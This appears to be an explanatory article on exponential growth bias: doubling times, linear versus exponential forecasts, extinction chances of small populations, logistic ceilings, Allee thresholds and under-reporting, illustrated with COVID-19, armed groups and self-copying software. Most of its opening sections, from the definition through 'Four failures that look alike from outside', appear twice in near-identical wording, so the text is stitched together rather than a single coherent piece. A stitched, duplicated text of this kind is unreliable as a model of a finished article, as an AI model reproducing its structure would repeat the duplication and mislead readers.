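# Exponential growth bias and linear extrapolation in reading early threats

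## Compounding growth and the error of projecting it as a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the tendency of people to underestimate a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so does an epidemic in its first weeks, when nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease. Psychologists have studied the error since the 1970s, at first with invented figures for air pollution and later with loans, pensions and COVID-19. People who expect steady increases from a threat that keeps doubling will think they have far more time than they do, and will tend to act late. It is harder to establish how often the error explains late action, because officials delay for many other reasons and many small threats never become large ones.

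### Two ways to extend the same two counts

Growth is compounding, or exponential, when each period's increase is proportional to the size already reached. The growth rate is that increase as a share of the current size. A population of infected people, fighters or copies of a program grows at its net growth rate, which is the rate at which new members join minus the rate at which members drop out. A group of 100 that gains 20 members a day and loses 6 has a net growth rate of 14% a day.

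At a constant growth rate, a quantity takes as long to grow from 100 to 200 as from one million to two million. This interval is the doubling time, T. The physicist Albert Bartlett spent much of his career trying to get people to calculate it. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), he estimated it without logarithms by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which gives five days for growth of 14% a day. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recommend the same shortcut with 72 instead of 70. Both versions become less accurate at high rates. At 26% a day, dividing 72 by the rate gives 2.8 days, but the true doubling time is 3.

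If a threat numbers N0 today, its size after t days is

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

Linear extrapolation is the rival method. It takes the latest absolute increase and adds it again each period.

Suppose the count of a threat was 50 five days ago and is 100 today. Those two figures fit a doubling every five days and a gain of 50 every five days equally well.

| Days from now | Doubling every five days | Adding 50 every five days |
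|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 400 | 200 |
| 15 | 800 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 300 |
| 25 | 3,200 | 350 |
| 30 | 6,400 | 400 |

After five days the two forecasts differ by 50, which patchy reporting could easily account for. After 30 days the exponential forecast is sixteen times the linear one, and half of its 6,400 total comes from the last five days.

New counts help less than one might hope. A forecaster who updated every five days, each time projecting the newest increase forward, would raise her day-30 forecast for the doubling threat from 400 to 700, then 1,200, 2,000, 3,200 and 4,800. All six forecasts are too low.

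Few people need draw a perfectly straight line for the bias to do damage. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in a definition that Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, adopt, call it "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, define it more loosely, as partial neglect of compounding. Their model treats a person's belief as a weighted average of the true curve and simple interest:

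belief(t) = α · N0(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) · N0(1 + rt)

Here r is the growth rate per period, t is the number of periods, and α runs from 0 (full bias) to 1 (no bias). In the example, r is 100% per five days, so a fully biased person expects 700 after six periods, adding 100% of today's 100 each time, as in simple interest. Linear extrapolation gives 400 because it adds only the 50 just observed each time. Someone with an α of 0.5 expects 3,550.

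In an older model, which Schonger and Sele also set out, people accept that growth compounds but use too small an exponent. A person who halves the exponent believes in effect that the threat doubles every ten days, and expects 800. So someone can know that growth is exponential and still underestimate the total by a factor of eight. Both are "as-if" models, which are meant to predict people's answers without describing how people reach them.

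### How much time is left

Response capacity, K, is the size of threat that the available means can still contain: the patients a hospital system can treat, say, or the number of fighters a garrison can hold off. Rearranging the doubling formula gives the time until a threat of size N reaches it:

time left = T · log2(K/N)

With a capacity K of 10,000 and a doubling time of five days, a threat of 100 is at 1% of capacity and will reach the limit in 6.6 doublings, or about 33 days. A threat of 2,500 is at 25% and will reach it in two doublings, or ten days.

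Linear extrapolation overestimates how long a compounding threat will take to reach a given limit. The error is largest when the threat is smallest, and the estimate becomes roughly right only when little time is left to use it. For example, a threat that doubles every five days will grow from 100 to a limit of 10,000 in about 33 days. At 100, it has grown by 50 in the last five days, so a straight line puts the limit 990 days away, thirty times the true figure. At 2,500, it has grown by 1,250 in the last five days, so a straight line puts the limit 30 days away, three times the true figure.

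King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, illustrate the same arithmetic with an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows in six. They add that exponential growth need not be fast, since an epidemic can compound from the start and still add cases slowly at first. Schonger and Sele warn that believing exponential growth is always very fast could be dangerous, because people who believe this may conclude that a slow early rise cannot be exponential.

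Because the time left depends on the logarithm of K, extra capacity adds surprisingly little time. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 adds exactly one doubling time, which is five days in the example. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) made this point about hospitals in the spring of 2020, when cases in Europe were doubling roughly every three days. They noted that even the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would have added only three days. Slowing the growth adds much more time. If the doubling time rises from five days to ten, the time left at 1% of capacity rises from 33 days to 66.

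The doubling time is therefore the figure to ask for, but public discussion often uses a different one. Discussion of COVID-19 centred on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, which does not measure how quickly those infections occur. As Pellis and colleagues point out, one early study derived a reproduction number of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but the same number is compatible with a doubling time of about 3.5 days if people pass the infection on sooner. An outbreak at 1% of capacity would reach capacity in about 49 days at the slower rate and about 23 days at the faster one.

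Some capacities, such as protective equipment or ammunition, are stocks that run down. These need a slightly different formula, which Bartlett worked out for fuels. A stock R, with current use r0 per day growing at rate k, lasts (1/k) · ln(kR/r0 + 1) days. For example, 10,000 masks last 100 days at a steady 100 a day, but only about 19 days if daily use starts at 100 and doubles every five days.

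### What a delay costs

Each doubling time of delay doubles the size of the threat responders face. In the example, a response that starts today faces 100, one that starts in five days faces 200, and one that starts in 15 days faces 800. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of pandemics*, write that after k missed generations of infection, the outbreak is larger by a factor of roughly R^k, where R is the reproduction number. They add that a measure that leaves R above 1 slows the growth without ending it, so it delays the wave but most of it still comes.

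Measures also take time to work. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show an effect in case counts, long enough for cases to grow eightfold if they double every three days. Responders should subtract any such lag from the time left. With a nine-day lag, the threat at 25% of capacity, which seemed to leave ten days, leaves one day to decide.

Slowing growth has a large benefit, which people who project a straight line underestimate. Lengthening the doubling time from five days to ten cuts the day-30 total from 6,400 to 800, a reduction of 5,600. Someone who expects a total of only 400 thinks that even the most drastic measure could avoid no more than 300. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, named this underestimation mitigation bias. Their scenario starts from 974 infections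 and reaches about a million cases after 30 days at 26% daily growth, compared with about 13,000 at 9%. The slower rate delays the millionth case by about 50 days.

This assumes that the doubling continues. It can't continue forever, and some threats die out long before they reach any limit, so how much harm delay does depends on whether the threat keeps growing. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) argue that the bias probably does make governments act late, but they also warn that responding to every fast-growing novelty with swift and fierce regulation would be overly cautious.

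### Four failures that look alike from outside

At least four different failures could explain why an official lets a threat double four times without responding, and the record would look much the same for each.

He may be wrong about the past. In the example, he might think the threat numbered 80 five days ago, and so believe it has grown by 20 when it has grown by 50. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested for this mistake by asking Americans in March 2020 to state the coronavirus case totals for the previous five days. On average, participants overestimated the totals for the early days and underestimated those for the last days, so the growth they described was close to linear.

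He may instead know both counts, 50 and 100, and wrongly project 400 in a month. Lammers and colleagues isolated this error in a different study. They told every participant the current count and the three-day doubling time before asking for a forecast 15 days ahead, so ignorance of past growth could not explain a low answer.

Even an accurate forecaster can make the further mistake of undervaluing early action. Suppose the official correctly expects 6,400 but assumes that a measure that doubles the doubling time will halve the total, to 3,200. The right answer is 800. Schonger and Sele tested whether this mistake is just a result of bad projection by comparing each subject's estimate of the cases avoided with the gap between that subject's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. More than half gave an estimate smaller than their own forecasts implied, which suggests that people find a change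 in growth harder to judge than growth itself.

The official may also understand all of this and wait anyway. The burdens of acting fall immediately on identifiable people. He may lack the legal power or the money, or he may be betting, sometimes reasonably, that the growth will stop by itself. Teichman and Zamir separate exponential growth bias from present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later harms, and from motivated reasoning, the handling of information to reach a desired conclusion. They also describe a mixed case in which a politician understands the numbers but follows voters who do not. I suspect that case files could not easily show when this has happened.

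## Compounding growth and the error of projecting it as a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the tendency of people to underestimate a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so does an epidemic in its first weeks, when nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease. Psychologists have studied the error since the 1970s, at first with invented figures for air pollution and later with loans, pensions and COVID-19. People who expect a doubling threat to grow by equal steps will think they have far more time than they do, and will tend to act late. It is harder to establish how often the error explains late action, because officials delay for many other reasons and many small threats never become large ones.

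### Two ways to extend the same two counts

Growth is compounding, or exponential, when each period's increase is proportional to the size already reached. The growth rate is that increase as a share of the current size. For a population of infected people, fighters or copies of a program, the relevant measure is the net growth rate, which is the rate at which members join minus the rate at which they drop out. A group of 100 that gains 20 members and loses 6 in a day has a net growth rate of 14% a day.

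At a constant growth rate, a quantity takes as long to go from 100 to 200 as from one million to two million. This interval is the doubling time, T. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives a way to estimate it without logarithms, by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. At 14% a day, the answer is five days. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) recommends the same shortcut with 72 in place of 70. Both versions become less accurate at high rates. At 26% a day, using 72 gives 2.8 days, but the true figure is about 3 days.

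If a threat numbers N0 today, its size after t days is

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

Linear extrapolation is the rival method. It takes the latest absolute increase and adds it again each period.

Suppose a threat numbered 50 five days ago and numbers 100 today. Those two counts fit a doubling every five days and a gain of 50 every five days equally well.

| Days from now | Doubling every five days | Adding 50 every five days |
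|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 400 | 200 |
| 15 | 800 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 300 |
| 25 | 3,200 | 350 |
| 30 | 6,400 | 400 |

Suppose there are 100 cases today, and one forecast adds 10 cases a day while another doubles the total every five days. After five days the forecasts are 150 and 200, a gap that patchy reporting could easily explain. After 30 days the straight-line forecast is 400 and the doubling forecast is 6,400, sixteen times as many, and half of those 6,400 cases were added in the last five days.

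Updating a linear forecast with new counts reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose a forecaster facing the doubling threat updates every five days, each time projecting the newest increase forward. Her forecasts for day 30 rise from 400 to 700, 1,200, 2,000, 3,200 and finally 4,800, all of them too low.

People need not draw a perfectly straight line for the bias to do damage. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in a definition that Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, adopt, call it "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, define it more loosely, as partial neglect of compounding. Their model treats a person's belief as a weighted average of the true curve and simple interest:

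belief(t) = α · N0(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) · N0(1 + rt)

Here r is the growth rate per period, t counts periods, and α runs from 0 (full bias) to 1 (no bias). In the example r is 100% per five days, so a fully biased person expects 700 after six periods, because simple interest adds 100% of today's 100 each period. Linear extrapolation gives only 400, because it repeats the increase of 50 just observed. Someone with α at 0.5 expects 3,550.

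In an older model, which Schonger and Sele also set out, people accept that growth compounds but shrink the exponent. Someone who halves it believes in effect that the threat doubles every ten days, and expects 800. They know that growth is exponential but still underestimate it by a factor of eight. Both models are "as-if" models, which are meant to predict people's answers without describing how people reach them.

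### How much time is left

Response capacity, K, is the size of threat that the available means can still contain: the patients a hospital system can treat, say, or the number of fighters a garrison can hold off. Rearranging the doubling formula gives the time until a threat of size N reaches it:

time left = T · log2(K/N)

If K is 10,000 and the doubling time stays at five days, a threat of 100 is at 1% of capacity and 6.6 doublings, or about 33 days, from the limit. A threat of 2,500 is at 25% of capacity and two doublings, or ten days, from the limit.

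Linear extrapolation overestimates how long a compounding threat will take to reach a given limit, and the error is largest when the threat is smallest. Suppose a threat doubles every five days and the limit is 10,000. At 100, it has grown by 50 in the last five days, and continuing at that pace would take 990 days to reach the limit, about thirty times the true figure of 33 days. At 2,500, it has grown by 1,250 in the last five days, and the same method gives 30 days, three times the true figure of 10.

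King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, illustrate exponential growth with an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows in six minutes, but after five minutes it is only about 1.5% full. They add that exponential growth need not be fast, and that an epidemic can compound from the start and still add cases at a modest pace for a while. Schonger and Sele warn that believing exponential growth is always very fast could be dangerous, since people who believe this may conclude that a slow early rise cannot be exponential.

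The time left depends on the logarithm of the capacity K, so extra capacity adds little time. Doubling K from 10,000 to 20,000 adds exactly one doubling time, which is five days in the example. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) made this point about hospitals in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*. They estimated that unchecked COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled roughly every three days, so even the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would have delayed overload by only about three days. Slowing the growth adds much more time. If the doubling time goes from five days to ten, the time left at 1% of capacity goes from 33 days to 66.

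The doubling time is therefore the figure to ask for, but it is often not the one quoted. Public discussion of COVID-19 centred on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, which doesn't show how quickly those infections happen. Pellis and colleagues point out that one early study derived a reproduction number of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, but the same 2.2 is compatible with a doubling time of about 3.5 days if people pass the infection on sooner. An outbreak at 1% of capacity would reach full capacity in about 49 days at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

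Capacities that run down, such as stocks of protective equipment or ammunition, need a slightly different formula, which Bartlett worked out for natural resources. If a stock R is used at r0 per day now and daily use grows at rate k, it lasts (1/k) · ln(kR/r0 + 1) days. A stock of 10,000 masks lasts 100 days at a steady 100 a day, but about 19 days if use starts at 100 a day and doubles every five days.

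### What a delay costs

Each doubling time of delay doubles the size of the threat. In the example, responders face 100 if they start today, 200 if they start in five days, and 800 if they start in 15 days. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) estimates that after k missed generations of infection, the outbreak is larger by a factor of roughly R^k, where R is now the reproduction number. The paper adds that measures leaving R above 1 slow the growth without ending it, and so mostly postpone the wave.

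Measures also take time to work. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show an effect in case counts. With a three-day doubling time, cases grow eightfold in nine days. Responders should subtract any such lag from the time left. With a nine-day lag, responders to the threat at 25% of capacity have one day to decide, not the ten they seemed to have.

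Slowing exponential growth has a large benefit that people who project a straight line underestimate. Lengthening the doubling time from five days to ten cuts the day-30 total from 6,400 to 800, a reduction of 5,600. Someone who expects a total of only 400 will think that even stopping growth completely could reduce it by no more than 300. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, named this underestimation "mitigation bias". Their scenario starts with 974 infections, which grow to about a million cases after 30 days at 26% a day, compared with about 13,000 at 9%. Measured in time, the slower rate delays the millionth case by about 50 days.

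All of this assumes that the doubling continues. No threat can double forever, and some die out long before they reach any limit, so the harm from delay depends on whether growth continues. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) think the bias probably does make governments act late, but they warn that responding to every new, fast-growing phenomenon with swift and fierce regulation would be overly cautious.

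### Four failures that look alike from outside

At least four different failures could explain why an official let a threat double four times without responding, and each would leave much the same record.

The official may be wrong about past numbers. In the example, the official thinks the threat numbered 80 five days ago, and so believes it has grown by 20 when it has grown by 50. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested for this mistake by asking Americans in March 2020 to state the coronavirus case totals for the previous five days. On average, participants overestimated the totals for the early days and underestimated those for the last days, which flattens the curve into something close to a straight line.

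Another official may know both counts, 50 and 100, but wrongly project 400 in a month. Lammers and colleagues isolated this error in a different study. They told every participant the current count and the three-day doubling time before asking for a forecast 15 days ahead, so ignorance of past growth could not explain a low answer.

Even someone who forecasts growth accurately can still undervalue early action. Suppose the official correctly expects 6,400 cases but assumes that a measure which doubles the doubling time will halve the total, to 3,200. The right answer is 800. To test whether this mistake is just another result of poor projection, Schonger and Sele compared each subject's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between that subject's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. More than half gave an estimate smaller than their own forecasts implied, which suggests that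 people find a change in growth harder to judge than growth itself.

An official who understands exponential growth may still wait, because acting places immediate burdens on identifiable people, because the legal power or money is missing, or because the official is betting, sometimes reasonably, that the growth will stop by itself. Teichman and Zamir distinguish exponential growth bias from present bias, giving too little weight to later harms, and from motivated reasoning, handling information to reach the conclusion one wants. They also describe a mixed case in which a politician who understands the numbers follows voters who don't.

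The right remedy for a delayed response depends on its cause. More accurate counts can help an official who is mistaken about what has already happened, but not one who lacks the votes to act. Teichman and Zamir cite research on retirement saving suggesting that committing people to a plan in advance may cure procrastination but worsen the harm from exponential growth bias.

Historical records rarely show whether officials failed to grasp exponential growth or grasped it and hesitated for other reasons. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the governments of the UK had "clear and compelling advice" by mid-March 2020 about what exponential growth would do, and the mandatory lockdown came on 23 March. Ministers had therefore been warned, but they may not have understood how much harm a few more days of delay would do. Teichman and Zamir accept that nobody can make strong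 causal claims about the bias and public policy, but they judge it very likely that underestimating exponential growth was one of several reasons why countries responded late to COVID-19.

### Epidemics, armed groups and software

Growth can compound when existing members bring in new ones, as when infected people infect others. An armed group that wins money, weapons or prestige can use them to recruit, so its intake may rise with its size, though nothing guarantees this the way biology does for a virus. Software that copies itself to new machines can also compound if each copy makes more. In all three cases, growth slows once hosts, recruits or machines run short.

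They differ in their doubling time and in how it compares with the time responders need. If a response takes ten days to organise, a threat that doubles every five days will have grown to four times its original size by then, and one that doubles daily to 1,024 times.

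## What small early numbers can and cannot show

The arithmetic of doubling applies only to a threat that is growing, and it can be hard to tell whether a small one is. Ten infected people may be the start of an epidemic or the end of a chain of infections that is petering out. The usual tool for this problem is the birth-death model, in which each member of a population brings in new members at an average rate of b a day and drops out at an average rate of d a day, independently of the rest. Starting from N0 members, the expected size after t days is

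N(t) = N0 · e^((b−d)t)

The net growth rate is b − d, and if it is positive, the doubling time is ln 2/(b − d). The starting size does not affect the sign of b − d. Whether a group starts with three members or three hundred, it will grow on average if they recruit faster than they drop out, and it will shrink if they drop out faster.

### Chance in small populations

Suppose b is 0.3 and d is 0.2 per day, so that the expected doubling time is about seven days. If the two rates were swapped, the population would be expected to halve about every seven days. A health officer who doesn't know which case she faces counts ten infected people one Monday and ten again the next. A growing outbreak would be expected to reach 20, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure) of 10. A shrinking one would be expected to fall to five, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A second count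 of ten is therefore unremarkable if the outbreak is growing and only mildly surprising if it is shrinking. If she had started with 1,000 infected people, a growing outbreak would be expected to reach about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, so an unchanged count after a week would have ruled out growth at that rate.

The standard deviations come from a variance formula that Lindström (2021), in *On the stochastic engine of transmittable diseases in exponentially growing populations*, credits to Bailey's work of 1964:

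variance = N0 · (b+d)/(b−d) · e^((b−d)t) · (e^((b−d)t) − 1)

The spread relative to the expected size is inversely proportional to the square root of the starting population, N0, so a starting population a hundred times larger makes the relative spread ten times smaller.

Bad luck can also wipe out a population that is growing on average. The problem is an old one: Watson and Galton were studying the extinction of human families in 1874, as *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* recounts. For a single founder, let q be the probability that the line eventually dies out. The first event is either a loss, with probability d/(b+d), which ends the line, or an addition, with probability b/(b+d), which leaves two members whose lines must both die out. So

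q = d/(b+d) + q² · b/(b+d)

When b exceeds d, the relevant solution is q = d/b. The founders' lines are independent, so all N0 of them fail with probability

(d/b)^N0

If the birth rate is no larger than the death rate, extinction is certain. With a birth rate of 0.3 and a death rate of 0.2, the chance of extinction is about 67% for a population with one founder, 13% with five founders, and less than 2% with ten.

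Outbreaks that die out early are therefore weak evidence of safety. If three infected travellers arrive separately in a country with these rates, there is a 30% chance that all three chains of infection will die out, and the fourth traveller will be as dangerous as the first. Most failures happen quickly, and 56% of chains with a single founder are gone within ten days. Anyone who hears only about the chains that survive will overestimate the growth rate. At ten days the average over all chains is 2.7 members, but the average over surviving chains is about six, which suggests a doubling time of under four days when the real one is seven.

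A slow start is ambiguous too, since every exponential curve begins slowly. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, tried to separate ordinary slow starts from real delays in 36 populations of hoofed animals introduced to new places. They compared each population's doubling time with the shortest its species' breeding biology would allow. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska grew from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.47 years, close to the minimum of 2.40. One American population of sika deer took 7.1 years to double, compared with a minimum of 2.3. Seventeen of the 36 populations grew slowly enough to count as delayed. However, 28 of the studies behind these figures had only two counts, so they can't show whether a population grew steadily at a mediocre rate or stagnated for decades and then grew quickly.

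Some delays before rapid growth are real. Kelly and colleagues mention the heath banksia, a shrub introduced to South Africa that stayed in its lag phase for over 40 years until several fires made it suddenly abundant. An ecologist who measured its growth in year 30 might have been right that the population was barely growing, but a forecast for year 50 based on that measurement would have been wrong because the fires changed the growth rate.

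### Where growth levels off

The simplest description of saturation is the logistic curve, which scales exponential growth down by the share of the ceiling that the population has already filled:

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/L)

Here r is the net growth rate while the population is small, and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate per member is still 99% of r. The population adds members fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then growth slows. Even near the ceiling, the population can die out by chance, but according to *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010), the average time to extinction increases exponentially with the ceiling, so in practice a large population persists.

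Responders mainly need to know whether the ceiling is above or below their response capacity. If a disease can reach at most 5,000 people and the hospitals can treat 10,000, responders don't need to worry about the doubling time. Early counts cannot show which side of capacity the ceiling is on. The table follows three populations that start at 100 and initially double every five days.

| Days from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
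|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 198 |
| 10 | 400 | 400 | 388 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,598 | 1,391 |
| 30 | 6,400 | 6,360 | 3,926 |
| 40 | 25,600 | 24,963 | 7,211 |
| 60 | 409,600 | 290,600 | 9,764 |

After ten days, a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the count by 3%, far less than the usual noise in reporting. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. They also construct curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free counts below that point would not reveal the ceiling.

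Sandberg and colleagues find that logistic curves fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present, whatever their true values. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance from the start.

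A visible bend in the curve is not much more informative than small early numbers. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a strict lockdown, when growth had clearly slowed. The model matched the past well, but parameter values that fitted about equally well gave very different forecasts. The epidemic peaked in 26% of cases and settled into slower exponential growth in the other 74%. Spain did reach a peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not prove that 26% was too low. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data and still got a wide range of forecasts, which suggests that better counting alone would not have narrowed the range much.

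Knowledge from outside the data can help more. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and in a simple, evenly mixing population, an epidemic starts to recede once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number at the outset. But as Sandberg and colleagues point out, R is highly uncertain in the early days of a new disease, when the estimate would be most valuable.

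### Groups too small to grow

So far b and d have been the same at every population size, apart from crowding near the ceiling. In some populations the members help one another, for instance by finding mates or confusing predators, so additions per member rise as the population grows. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. If it is strong enough, the population shrinks when it is below a threshold size and grows when it is above it.

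Suppose each member of a group of N people brings in 0.3 · N/(N+50) new members a day. This rate is almost zero for a lone member and nearly 0.3 in a very large group. If the group loses 0.2 per member a day, additions match losses at exactly 100 members. A group of 40 shrinks by about 7% a day, a group of 200 grows by 4%, and a group of 1,000 grows by nearly 9%. Someone who has watched 20 groups of 40 fade away has good evidence about groups of 40 but very little about a group of 200. Assuming that the larger group will also fade is a different mistake from exponential growth bias, because the observer has judged past growth correctly, and an exponential forecast would fail as well as a linear one. Thresholds can also help responders, who need only push the group below 100 and keep it there while it declines.

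The best field evidence comes from the gypsy moth, a forest pest that has been spreading across the United States since 1869. The females cannot fly, and the males find them by scent. This works poorly over long distances, so moths in a sparse colony often fail to mate. In *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar*, Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011) used catches from scent-baited traps to see which isolated colonies were still there a year later. The network had more than 100,000 traps a year in the later years. Colonies covering a larger area persisted more often in all 12 pairs of years. After allowing for area, denser colonies persisted more often in ten of the 12. In most places where traps caught moths, the area at which half the colonies died out was between 1 and 100 square kilometres.

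By the extinction formula, larger colonies survive more often even when every moth breeds equally well, so persistence alone would not prove a threshold. Vercken and colleagues have better evidence from yearly changes in colony area, which fitted the prediction that colonies below the critical size shrink even when they don't vanish. A separate model built from the moth's known biology also produced a threshold.

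A model can produce a threshold that nobody built into it. In *ASCENT*, a simulation of a wild population on the island of Príncipe, groups that began with fewer than about 300 individuals collapsed and larger ones recovered, purely because of mating chances, geography and survival. Thresholds can also move, and *Pushed beyond the brink* includes a proof that random swings in the environment can create one where cooperation alone is too weak to do so. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) derive a threshold for collaborating AI agents. An armed group that folds while small may also have been below a threshold of this kind.

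### What the official count leaves out

Official counts usually understate a threat. Suppose cases double every five days, reports run ten days behind, and only one case in ten is ever reported. A published figure of 100 then means there were 1,000 cases ten days ago, and after two doublings there are 4,000 today. If the response capacity is 10,000 cases, the published figure suggests that cases will exceed it in 33 days, when in fact they will do so in less than seven.

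In general, if s is the share of cases that reports pick up,

reported count = s · N · 2^(−lag/T)

and the correction to the time left is the reporting lag plus T · log2(1/s). In the example that is 10 days for the lag and about 17 for the missing cases. Some capacities, such as hospital beds, only have to cope with cases that come to light anyway, and then only the lag needs correcting.

These errors distort the total more than the growth rate. Pellis and colleagues point out that missing a constant share of cases leaves the exponential trend unchanged, so if reported cases double every five days, actual cases do too. This no longer holds if the share changes. If a laboratory can confirm only a fixed number of cases a day, its cumulative total will rise in a straight line however fast the disease is spreading. Extending that line will correctly predict the number of confirmed cases but give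 a poor forecast of the epidemic.

In early February 2020, infections were growing in the United States but testing was not. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of local symptomatic infections detected fell to 1.5% on 24 February and stayed below 10% for about a month. By 12 March, authorities had reported 1,514 locally acquired cases, while the median estimate of actual infections was 108,689. The 95% interval ran from 1,023 to over 14 million because the only US outcome they fitted was a total of 39 deaths. A safer conclusion is that infections had probably passed 10,000, as they did in 82.5% of the simulations.

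A rise in the share of infections detected can also exaggerate growth. After a large increase in testing, the median estimate of that share rose from 1.5% to 17.6% in the 17 days to 12 March. If these estimates are right, reported cases would have doubled three or four times in that period even if the number of new infections each day had not changed. An official relying only on case counts would have underestimated growth in February and overestimated it in March.

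A larger, familiar threat can also mask a small compounding one. American health departments were tracking respiratory illness in clinics and emergency rooms, but *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* reports that these systems detected nothing unusual as the virus began to accelerate, because there was so much seasonal influenza. When Santa Clara County in California tested patients at four urgent care centres in the first half of March, about 8% of those with respiratory symptoms had COVID-19.

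### Waiting for better data

An official with a small, uncertain count can act now and risk a false alarm, or wait for better data and risk a larger threat. Suppose that responding to a threat that would have faded anyway wastes F, and that waiting adds D in damage if the threat is real. If the extra data will settle the question, acting now is the better choice when the probability that the threat is real exceeds

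F/(F + D)

Suppose an official faces a possible threat that has grown from 50 members to 100 in the last five days. Each member causes one unit of damage, and a false alarm causes 100 units. If the threat is real and doubles every five days, waiting ten days adds 300 members, so the official should act if the probability that it is real is above 25%. An official who projects a straight line expects the wait to add only 100 members, and will not act until that probability exceeds 50%. For a 20-day wait, the thresholds are about 6% and 33%. To an observer, exponential growth bias could therefore look like an insistence on stronger proof.

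By this calculation, waiting can also be the better choice. If only one in 50 threats of this kind grows, a 20-day wait is right even for someone who forecasts the growth perfectly. Responding at once to all 50 would waste 4,900 units on false alarms and save only 1,500 on the threat that grows.

*Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) examines the same trade-off in a simulated livestock disease that starts on one farm out of 1,000. Vaccinating a farm cost 0.8 times as much as losing one to infection, and the authorities could vaccinate only once. On average, the cheapest day to vaccinate was day 40. Waiting allowed some outbreaks to die out without vaccination, and it gave the authorities a better estimate of how many farms to vaccinate. Either benefit alone justified a delay of about four weeks.

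The simulation settings favored waiting, though. Vaccination cost nearly as much as the disease, and each infected farm infected only 1.5 others over an average of ten days. That gives a doubling time of 14 days, or about three doublings in 40 days. By the birth-death formula, 63% of outbreaks would have died out by then, nearly all of the two-thirds that would ever die out by chance. If cases doubled every three days, as COVID-19 cases did in Europe, the outbreak would grow about 10,000-fold in 40 days. Thompson and colleagues propose reconsidering every week whether acting now is cheaper than acting later, rather than waiting for a fixed period. In their simulations, this cost less than acting at a preset date or number of infected farms.

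Waiting also helps little if the new data will not settle the question, as with the officer who counted ten cases twice. Measuring faster may help more. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a policy that responds automatically to case counts. In that model, cutting the delay in the counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and slightly reduced the average severity of the restrictions.

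A straight-line forecast is sometimes reasonable. Over a period much shorter than the doubling time, linear and exponential forecasts give nearly the same result. If a threat doubles every five days, adding the latest daily increase to today's total gives a forecast for tomorrow that is less than 2% too low. A straight line also works well around the middle of a logistic curve. With a ceiling of 10,000 and an initial doubling time of five days, daily additions stay at or above five-sixths of their maximum for about 12 days.

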